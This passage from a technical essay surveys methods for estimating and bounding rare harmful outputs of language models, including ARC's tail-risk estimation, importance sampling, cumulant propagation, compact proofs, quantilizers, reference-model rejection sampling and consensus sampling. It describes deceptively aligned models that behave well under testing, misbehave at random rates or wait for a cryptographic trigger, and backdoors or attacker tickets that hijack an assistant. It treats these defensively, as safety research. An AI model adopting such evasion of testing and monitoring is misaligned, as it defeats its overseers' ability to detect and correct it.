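More computation narrows the gap between the bounds only slowly. For Qwen3-4B on code, making the tolerance ten times smaller took about five times as many forward passes and reduced the average gap by a little over a third, from 0.247 to 0.153 in the last step. If that trend continued, a gap of one in a million would take around 10¹⁸ times as many passes. This extrapolates from only two steps, but the estimate is so large that such a gap would be impractical even if the estimate were far too high. The tokens that BEAVER drops are another obstacle, since they made up about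 2% of the probability on code and toxicity in the main tests.

A tool can compute exact probabilities when the model has few possible outputs. For example, if a grammar limits the operations assistant to 24 requests, twelve for logs and twelve for restarts, the tool can compute the probability of each request on a given ticket. There are too many possible free-text replies of a few hundred tokens to do the same for them. Sampling still works for such replies, because the rule of three does not depend on their length, but bounding the probability of failure at one in a million would take three million replies to a single ticket without a failure.

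## Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Sampling and tree searches such as BEAVER both require too much computation to show that an assistant fails less than once in a billion long replies. Some researchers therefore look for a good estimate instead of a guarantee.

Let M be a model, D an input distribution, and C a checker that outputs 1 for a forbidden output and 0 for a permitted one. Low probability estimation is the task of estimating the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D and failures are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that sampling then almost always gives an estimate of zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

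*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses the motivating example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm. ARC assumes that developers have a checker for such actions and can use it during training, but that running it on every output once the assistant is in use is impractical. If developers could estimate the probability of a catastrophic suggestion, they could adjust the weights to reduce it, even if nobody had ever seen one.

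### Why a deceptive model should fail more often

Suppose the engineering assistant intends to cause harm but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. ARC calls such a model deceptively aligned. Testers may never catch it, but however well it recognises tests, it will probably mistake one for a real opportunity occasionally. If it does so once in a trillion tests, its failure probability on the test distribution is about 10⁻¹².

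That is far too rare to observe, but a benign model's failure probability should be much lower. A catastrophic plan has many parts that all have to be right, so a benign model is extremely unlikely to produce one by accident. An estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still distinguish the two models.

A deceptive model could avoid detection without recognising tests if it misbehaved at random on one task in a billion. A million tests would have only a 0.1% chance of catching it, but over a billion real tasks it would have about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

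The argument depends on the checker and the input distribution. If a model can identify a harmful action that the checker has no chance of recognising, it can take that action and still appear benign. If harmless outputs trigger false alarms more often than a deceptive model makes mistakes, the false alarms hide the difference between deceptive and benign models. ARC concedes that it does not yet know how to build a suitable checker, but considers estimation the harder problem.

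A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that testers cannot produce, as in the signature backdoor described earlier. The signal could be the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects someone to solve one day. Even an accurate estimate of the probability of misbehavior would then be astronomically small.

### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton tested two families of methods on a simple version of the problem, using one-, two- and four-layer transformers with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The models used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the inputs. A "failure" meant the model chose a particular target token next.

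The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python and random Spanish tokens. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution to measure how often it produced each token. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate them.

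Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes failures more common, then corrects for the change by weighting each failing input x by D(x)/q(x). Suppose a model fails on only one input, which has a probability of one in a million under D. If q produces that input half the time, each failure counts as two in a million. Half of the draws are failures on average, so the estimate averages one in a million, the correct value. The estimate is right on average for any q that can produce every failing input. But if q makes some failures very unlikely, a limited number of draws will probably miss them and the estimate will be too low.

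Wu and Hilton built q in two ways. The first treats each position separately, measuring how much each possible token there tends to raise the target's score and making the helpful tokens more likely. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. They adapted the walk from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training.

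Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its activations (the numbers inside the network), and fits a probability distribution to them. It then calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the target token would have the highest score, so it doesn't need a failing input. The simpler of the two versions fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

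The more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, so 65,536 real inputs give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, enough to contain some very rare events. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, in which case some combinations may be far more or less common in reality than the method assumes.

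Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the bell curve method, which did little better than guessing the same number for every token. Treating positions separately worked better than the random walk on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones, probably because the larger models' outputs depend more on combinations of tokens.

Wu and Hilton still consider activation extrapolation worth pursuing because it doesn't have to find failing inputs. Importance sampling does, so training a model to lower its estimate is much the same as adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them. Such training fails when the search fails. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that makes a network computing SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, produce a chosen 256-bit output. Treating the outputs as random, however, immediately gives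 a sensible estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

The experiment was also much easier than the real problem. A company worried about a single token could block it, but a harmful plan may take hundreds of tokens and several actions.

### Which method is best depends on the scoring

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p by the formula

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero when the estimate is right. An estimate ten times too low scores about 6.7, and one ten times too high scores about 1.4, so the formula punishes underestimates more. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which many of the methods often gave. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. They needed the true probabilities to fit the curve, and nobody would have those in practice.

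In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions without this adjustment. Their scoring rule stays finite when the estimate is zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also added a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If one in ten survives each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million.

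When the scoring rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD's estimates tend to be too high, so it did better than the new method when the rule penalized underestimates much more. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The earlier ranking therefore depended partly on the adjustment and the scoring rule. A company deciding whether to release a model would probably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

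None of the methods was precise. The typical spread of their errors across tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the method and setting. The "true" probabilities were also uncertain, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is expected only about four times in 2³² runs. The new method explores activations that may not correspond to any possible text, and Parulekar and Liu state that the method cannot certify a model as safe.

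### Rare replies and larger numbers of queries

Chatbot developers may want to know the probability of a harmful reply to one particular question when the model samples its replies at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to this problem. The researchers first compared single replies with repeated sampling on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but with 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

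To find harmful replies sooner, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They sampled from this version and weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. If the two models differ too much, a few replies with huge weights dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore blended the unsafe model with the original, or switched to the original after the first few tokens.

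The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so it could not confirm estimates much below 10⁻⁴. The method could also miss a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version rarely gives. Small, non-adversarial rewordings of a request sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

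A company also needs to know how the risk of unwanted behaviour changes as the number of queries grows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from a small set of test queries. According to Parulekar and Liu's summary, the method estimates the probability of the behaviour for each test query, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to predict the risk for larger numbers of queries.

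For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 tickets has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁵, and the riskiest of 10,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the trend continues, the riskiest of 100,000 will have a failure probability of about 10⁻³. This forecast can be made without observing a failure during testing, but it also assumes that the new tickets come from the same distribution, which is false if an attacker writes a new kind of ticket.

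*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* criticises the 2025 work for relying on hand-crafted substitutes for the risk of each query. It uses its own estimates instead and reports accurate forecasts of average and worst-case harm on unseen queries.

### Estimating from the structure of a network

ARC's longer-term aim is to calculate failure probabilities from the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a checker that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the model and the checker shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

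10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas seeing all three conditions together would take about 10¹⁸.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the computation, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a function takes n bits, a rough calculation gives an average output of 0, and the function outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information gives 100/2ⁿ, because it adds the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. This makes sense for a model that may behave differently when nobody is testing it, though it seems unreasonable for an ordinary function.

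To raise its estimate, the estimator needs an explanation of why the function outputs 1. ARC expects this explanation to be a formal object that a program uses to compute the estimate, and that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

Averaging N samples gives a mean squared error of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the network's output. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well in about the same time as N runs of the network, given a suitable explanation no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor. An explanation could simply contain the answer, so the formal version requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

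The conjecture rests on the idea that when a network's behaviour departs from a simple prediction, it does so for a reason that can be explained. An estimator that only matched sampling would not find the catastrophes that sampling misses. But ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

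### A result for random networks

The clearest success so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (the plain networks described at the start) with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

The two-neuron network used earlier to explain bounds shows how the calculation begins. It computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are then normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The ReLU of such a variable has an average of 1/√π, or about 0.56. We can therefore calculate, without running the network on any input, that the average of y is about 1.13.

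In a deeper network, the calculation soon stops being exact because a ReLU's output is not normally distributed. Wu and colleagues describe each layer's activations by their cumulants, which include the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order numbers that measure how far a distribution is from normal. Their method, cumulant propagation, approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. Tracking higher orders takes more time but reduces the error in wide enough networks.

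For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method provably needs less time than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof applies to networks with polynomial activation functions instead of the ReLU, and it bounds the average error over random weights. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the method needed around 1,000 times less computation than sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

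The method's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. With the same amount of computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero. The method still outperformed sampling down to probabilities of around two in a hundred million.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. If the method worked for large models, developers could train them to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in any sample.

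The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The current method may fail on trained networks, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important and the method drops them. The missing "inductive step" would update the explanation after every training step, so that the estimator kept the cumulants that matter.

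### When the parts are not independent

Assuming independence can give a badly wrong answer. In an example from ARC, h is a complicated function that outputs 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, with no visible pattern. The first layer of a network passes on both x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again from x and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the network outputs 1 with probability 1, but treating x and h(x) as independent gives an estimate of 1/2.

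A method that models one layer at a time cannot capture how h(x) depends on x, so it treats h(x) as a coin flip. At the next layer, it treats the recomputed value as a second, independent flip. Two independent flips agree half the time, so the method's estimate is 0.5.

The error can be much larger. If a network caused a catastrophe whenever twenty such comparisons all came out equal, the method would estimate a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, for something that happens every time. To get the right answer, it would have to detect that the two layers perform the same computation. ARC concludes that an estimator must model all the layers together.

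Suppose a function is equally likely to output 0 on all N inputs or to output 1 on exactly one of them, and nobody can efficiently tell which. A reasonable estimate of the probability of a 1 is 1/(2N). But a method that considers only activations real inputs could produce can give a positive estimate only by including the input that produces a 1, which it cannot find. If the method also allows impossible combinations of activations, a network that checks its own consistency will appear to fail checks it always passes. ARC therefore suspects that a good estimator will track summary statistics that need not come from any actual distribution.

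### Compact proofs

Such mistakes cannot occur in a proof, because any independence it relies on must itself be proved. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how much understanding a network helps in proving something about it. They trained small one-layer transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, using 151 random seeds, and wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a lower bound on accuracy.

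The simplest strategy is to run the model on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but with a vocabulary of 64 numbers and four numbers per input, it takes about 16.8 million runs, and each extra number in the input multiplies the runs by 64. A shorter proof uses the weights to show that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, then bounds how much everything else could interfere. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of how the model works gave tighter bounds.

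The main obstacle was the unexplained part of the weights. Suppose it contributes 10,000 small errors of up to 0.01 each. A short proof that uses only their sizes must allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 100. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their total is usually around 1 or less. Unlike a proof, an estimator may assume this without a guarantee that it is true, which is why ARC expects estimates to work on larger networks than proofs can.

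Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later extended compact proofs to other small networks, trained on the multiplication tables of finite groups. Their explanation of how these networks work led to proofs of at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks they trained on one group, whereas earlier explanations had led to no useful bound. The proofs ran only about three times faster than trying every input. No such proof yet covers a modern language model, and a proof of 95% accuracy still allows failures on up to 5% of inputs, far more than one in a million.

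### Objections and ARC's replies

The hardness results in the previous section apply to estimates as well as bounds, because a model might misbehave exactly when its input solves a 3-SAT puzzle.

ARC replies that its estimator does not need to handle the worst case, only to match the information available to the model or its training process. A clause with three different variables holds for 7/8 of all assignments, so treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)ᶜ for the fraction of assignments that solve a puzzle with C clauses. For one puzzle with three clauses and five variables, the estimate is 67% and the true figure is 62.5% (20 out of 32). The formula gives the right average over randomly chosen puzzles if every clause has three different variables. It would be far too low if training had selected a puzzle with many solutions. But then the training process must have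 used information that favoured such puzzles, and ARC hopes to give the estimator the same information.

This standard is hard to pin down. Suppose the company wants the probability that a 100-word reply ends with a threat. Many unlikely conversations could lead to such a reply, and it is unclear what it would mean for the training process to know their total probability. The standard is clearer for a deceptive model that is waiting for a signal, because the model might contain its own forecast of when the signal will come. But extracting a hidden forecast is a version of an older unsolved problem, eliciting latent knowledge, and ARC acknowledges the close connection.

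Correlations between features of real inputs can also make an estimate wrong. Suppose the operations assistant fails on tickets that are angry, concern a database migration and arrive at the end of the month. If each is true of one ticket in a thousand, assuming independence gives a failure probability of one in a billion. But migrations at the end of the month may be what makes customers angry, so the true probability could be thousands of times higher. This correlation is a fact about customers, so there need not be any evidence of it in the weights.

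The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* answers that an estimator may learn about the world from samples. Training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, but nothing has shaped customers' tickets in that way. This is a fair reason to treat the model and the tickets differently, though it does not cover tickets from an attacker. Sampling tickets also still introduces ordinary sampling error, which is largest for the rare combinations that matter here.

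Another objection is that someone could scramble the weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which the same account describes as a way to rewrite any program so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. Analysing the weights of a model obfuscated this way would be no better than testing it. ARC proposes watching the training process and recording each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. If recording costs as much as training, the total cost doubles, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. But a company that buys a finished model cannot watch its training, and the dishonest firm in the earlier loan example would have no reason to let anyone watch.

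Training against an estimate can also exploit the estimator's errors, because gradient descent lowers the estimated probability of harm by whatever change works. Exploiting an error like the one with h may be easier than removing the harmful behaviour. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate on networks trained against it, which is a much stronger requirement than accuracy on networks trained without it.

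### What is still missing

The ARC researcher lists what the full plan would need: estimators for many kinds of network, tools that find structure during training and turn it into explanations, a way to handle real data, and a precise definition of the behaviour to reward. ARC has made much progress only on the estimators. On finding structure, the researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has spent little time on real data, and recently even less on defining what to reward.

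An optional fifth part, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason, such as when a model has deliberately fooled the checker. The researcher cannot say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

Even for random networks, Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the network is very deep, or when it is narrow and the required error is very small. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a public contest to improve its estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

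The gap is large even for tiny trained models. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still lack a full explanation. If such a network picks one of ten numbers, a mechanistic estimator with no other information about it can only estimate its accuracy as 10%.

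## Bounding a model by a trusted reference model

A useful bound on a large model's free-text replies takes too much computation, and an estimate may be wrong. The company could instead sample replies so that the assistant is never much more likely to give any particular reply than a second model the company trusts. This bound holds for every ticket, including one from an attacker.

Call the trusted model the reference model, G, and the whole system M. Suppose that for every input x and every output y:

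M(y | x) ≤ k · G(y | x).

Now take any set B of bad outputs. Adding up the inequality over all the outputs in B gives:

M(B | x) ≤ k · G(B | x).

If the reference model assigns probability p to the set of bad outputs, the system assigns it at most k·p. The same bound holds for every set of outputs, so the running system doesn't need a checker that recognises bad ones, unlike a system that masks outputs with a grammar. But someone has to establish that p is small, even on tickets written by an attacker.

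### The price in rejected replies

Rejection sampling can enforce the bound. Software draws a reply y from a capable model L, computes the probability of y under both models, and sends it with probability

min(1, k · G(y | x) / L(y | x)).

Otherwise the system abstains, for example by passing the ticket to an engineer. The probability that L proposes y and the software sends it is the smaller of L(y | x) and k · G(y | x), so it never exceeds the limit.

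Suppose the company trains a small reference model on its own past replies, and this model gives harmful replies a total probability of one in a billion. With k = 1,000, the probability that the assistant sends a harmful reply to any given ticket is at most one in a million. The table compares an ordinary ticket with one that has taken control of the capable model. It shows negligible probabilities as 0.

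| Reply | Reference model | Limit | Ordinary ticket: drawn | Ordinary ticket: sent | Attacker's ticket: drawn | Attacker's ticket: sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard confirmation | 0.05 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Diagnosis quoting the log | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct but unusual fix | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| All harmful replies | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | at most 10⁻⁶ |

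On the attacker's ticket, the system abstains about 90% of the time, as the company wants. On the ordinary ticket, it abstains 29.9% of the time and loses the most valuable replies. It accepts every standard confirmation but rejects two-thirds of the diagnoses and 99% of the unusual fixes.

Raising k to 10,000 cuts abstention on the ordinary ticket to 9% but weakens the bound to one in 100,000. The software could also keep k at 1,000 and draw up to five times. Abstention then falls to about 0.2%, and the bound becomes five in a million, because each draw is another chance to send a harmful reply.

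### Choosing among a trusted source's actions

An early version of this bound concerns agents that choose actions. An agent that maximises a utility function may find a strategy its designers never considered, such as making money on the stock market in a way that crashes it. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the research institute MIRI, proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q.

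A quantilizer keeps only the top share q of the base distribution, ranked by expected utility, and rescales it, which multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q. For any cost that is never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 10 times when q = 0.1. No other strategy with the same limit on each action's probability achieves higher expected utility, because the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows until none is left.

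The designers don't have to know what the cost is, but it has to be rare under the base distribution. The post *when to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people may forget to penalise some failures, but should notice mistakes they often make themselves. A quantilizer can still make a rare mistake common. If an engineer would choose a plan that corrupts the customer database once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might choose such a plan once in ten.

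Another post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, objects that the method gains little optimisation for the computation it uses. Picking from the best thousandth of actions provides about 10 bits of selection and takes about 1,000 draws from the base distribution. The post argues that training a bigger model for longer would probably be a better use of that computation. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, the 1/q factors multiply, so twenty steps at q = 0.1 allow a factor of 10²⁰ for the whole sequence.

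### Reference models without access to the data

The reason to trust a reference model is clearer for copyright, because a model that has never seen a novel is extremely unlikely to reproduce a page of it. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) calls a model near access-free if, for every copyrighted work, its output distribution is within a set number of bits of the distribution of a model trained without that work. In the strictest version, a limit of b bits means that no output is more than 2ᵇ times as likely as under the model trained without the work, so k = 2ᵇ.

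One construction splits the training data so that each work appears in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output and divides it by Z, the sum of these smaller probabilities over all outputs. No output is therefore more than k = 1/Z times as likely under the combined model as under either original model. For example, suppose each model recites a different memorised text half the time and the two otherwise agree. Then Z is 1/2, k is 2, and the combined model never produces either memorised text.

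The factor can be very large and still give a useful bound. Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to a collection of small photographs and trained an image generator on it. They then rejected any generated image whose probability under this generator was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times its probability under either half-data model. This removed 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 samples from the filtered model copied either picture. They estimate that a model without access to a given picture would produce it with probability about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so even a factor of 2⁵⁰¹ keeps the probability of an exact copy below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰.

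Removing dangerous documents from the training data might make a long, technical recipe improbable, but it would not make a short piece of harmful advice improbable. "Switch off the firewall" is only a few words long, and a model can write it without a secret source.

The reference model also reads the prompt. If a user pastes in a copyrighted text and asks for a copy, the reference model will probably reproduce it despite having been trained without it, and the bound then permits the protected model to do the same. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a word processor would also copy the text. For the operations assistant, it would be a serious failure, because a ticket containing "repeat this command to the engineer" could raise p to nearly 1.

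The definition leaves gaps even for copyright. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. The definition gives no guarantee across many prompts, or for a single prompt if it contains a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

### A reference model that never reads the prompt

An attacker cannot influence a reference model that ignores the ticket. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use such a model to keep a chatbot on its intended subject. They train a small guide model G only on text from that subject. Their algorithm, VALID, draws a reply y of N tokens from the capable model and accepts it if

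L(y | x) ≤ 2ᵇᴺ · G(y),

where b is an allowance in bits per token. After T rejections it abstains. The resulting bound is

M(y | x) ≤ T · 2ᵇᴺ · G(y), for every prompt x.

The proof considers one draw at a time. The system never sends a reply y that breaks the acceptance rule. If y satisfies the rule, the probability of drawing it is at most 2ᵇᴺ · G(y), and there are at most T draws. So if an attacker finds a prompt that makes a forbidden reply very likely, the software rejects that reply.

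Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer-science news and medical questions. When they set the allowance so that 10% of on-topic texts were rejected, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of off-topic texts in all three tests. In the medical test, the capable model had 8 billion parameters, and the guide had 184 million and was trained on about 200,000 questions and answers. The off-topic examples were general-knowledge answers. The capable model alone scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. Requiring a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic example reduced the score to 66.7%, and requiring 10⁻¹⁰ reduced it to 47.7%.

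Each bound applies to one exact text. If there are a million ways to word the same advice on tax fraud, a bound of 10⁻⁵ on each adds up to 10, and a probability bound above 1 guarantees nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot add up the bounds over all forbidden replies, so they use the largest bound in a finite set of examples. They suggest that a company handling ten requests a second could certify a bound of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. That is about right for one particular reply, but not for the total over all off-topic replies.

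To bound the model's chance of giving any harmful reply, the company would need to know the guide's total probability of producing one. The guide ignores the ticket, so this probability is the same for every ticket, and the company could bound it by sampling from the guide. But by the rule of three, showing that the probability is at most one in a billion takes three billion sampled replies, none of them harmful. The company would also need a checker that can recognise harmful replies in the sample.

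Because the guide scores a reply without using the prompt, its score also can't show whether the reply fits the prompt. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a sensible answer about tax reports but a bad one about showers. They suggest training the capable model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. This would help with showers, but the guide's score still wouldn't show whether "the billing service is healthy" is true today. They concede that the method probably can't align a model, only stop it from answering on other subjects.

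### When nobody knows which model to trust

The company might have several models and believe that most are safe, without knowing which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give an algorithm for this case. Suppose at least s of n models are safe. The software picks a model at random, draws an output y from it, and asks every model for the probability of y. It accepts y with probability

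(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all n probabilities).

After T rejected draws it abstains.

In each round, the probability of drawing and accepting y is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to y. This cannot exceed the average over the safe models, whichever models those are. Summing this bound over the bad outputs and the T rounds shows that the system's risk is at most T times the average risk of the safe models. T therefore corresponds to k, and the average of the safe models serves as the reference model, even though nobody has to identify which models are safe.

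How often the system abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no output in common. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the system abstains after T rounds with probability at most 0.9ᵀ. Bringing this bound below 10% takes 22 rounds, and the system's risk can then be up to 22 times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the models can improve on both abstention and worst-case risk.

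Consensus sampling is useful for failures that nobody can find by inspecting a model's output, such as the signature backdoor described earlier. With three models and s = 2, a dishonest supplier would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two of them. Kalai and colleagues tested a similar danger with two ordinary image generators and one that hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round of sampling and on none with four rounds.

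The test was easy because the two ordinary generators were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third gave all its probability to a single picture. For this setup, the formula predicts abstention of about 50% after one round and 6% after four. The results are consistent with those predictions, given the small sample. Models from different developers would overlap much less.

The guarantee fails if the models share a flaw, because it requires the safe models to be safe on the given prompt. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some jailbreaks work on many current models, and say that the method would need safer models to protect against them. Models from separate teams are less likely to share a flaw, but they tend to agree less on wording, so the method abstains more often.

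*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken consensus sampling. The theorem already covers such an attacker, so the attack cannot push the risk above the bound if enough models are safe. The paper proposes tracking failed draws and excluding models that appear unsafe for the task.

### Long replies and weak reference models

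Small per-token differences between the models multiply over a long reply. If the system may make each token 5% more likely than the reference model does, a 300-token reply can be about 2.3 million times as likely as under the reference model. The company could instead apply k to the whole reply, but then the software would reject most long replies, because the two models' probabilities for them usually differ by far more than k.

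VALID lets the factor grow with length. In the medical test, an allowance of 5.35 bits per token separated medical from off-topic answers best, which gives a factor of about 10¹⁶¹ for a 100-token answer. The bound on a single text still shrinks with length if the guide gives its tokens a typical probability below 2.5%. The bound on all harmful replies together is useful only if the guide's total probability of producing one is below 10⁻¹⁶¹, which sampling could not show.

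For copying, this growth matters less because the probability of an accidental copy shrinks faster as the passage gets longer. Vyas and colleagues trained two language models on separate data and found that the bound allowed an average of 0.228 bits per token, compared with about 3.2 bits of uncertainty in each token. If these averages held throughout a 100-token passage, the combined model could be about seven million times more likely than the reference model to produce it, but the chance of an accidental copy would be around 2⁻³²⁰. The combined model also predicted text slightly better than the originals, so the protection did not reduce quality in this test.

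Staying close to a much weaker model is harder. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) pairs a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, it blends the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the large model as a budget allows. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the budget starts smaller for prompts the large model appears to have memorised.

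When the small model wrote biographies alone, web searches supported 9% of its claims. The blend reached 53% while removing at least three-quarters of the measurable difference in copying between the two models. It ran about 1.1 times slower than the large model. A capable system can therefore remain much more useful than its reference model. But an allowance of one bit per token over the 200-token outputs would add up to a factor of about 10⁶⁰. This factor is tolerable for exact copies of long passages, but far too large for harmful advice that the small model might also give.

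The main version from He and colleagues also limits only the average logarithm of the ratio (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), not its maximum. With the average limited to one bit, an event with a probability of one in a billion under the reference model can reach about 4%, compared with two in a billion when the maximum is limited to one bit. He and colleagues also tested a version that limits the maximum, which produced more fluent but less factual text for the same protection.

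Kalai and colleagues see low overlap as a problem for further research. They point out that differences need not keep multiplying, because a good model that has started with one punctuation style tends to continue with it. They also suggest having large models give short hints to a small trusted model, which then writes the answer, or keeping only the small model's answers that pass a quality test. Like a quantilizer, the second method can make bad answers more likely. If one in a million of the small model's answers passes the test, a bad answer can become up to a million times as likely.

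Overlap is much easier to achieve when there are few possible outputs. Three models that each choose one of twelve services to restart will often agree, and consensus sampling could then stop a single backdoored model from forcing a restart to which the other two assign very low probability.

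## What a bound on rare failures is worth in deployment

Suppose the company has a true bound: on tickets from the input distribution D, the assistant gives a harmful reply with probability at most ε, which is one in a million. Getting from "failure is provably rare" to "the system is safe enough" takes four premises:

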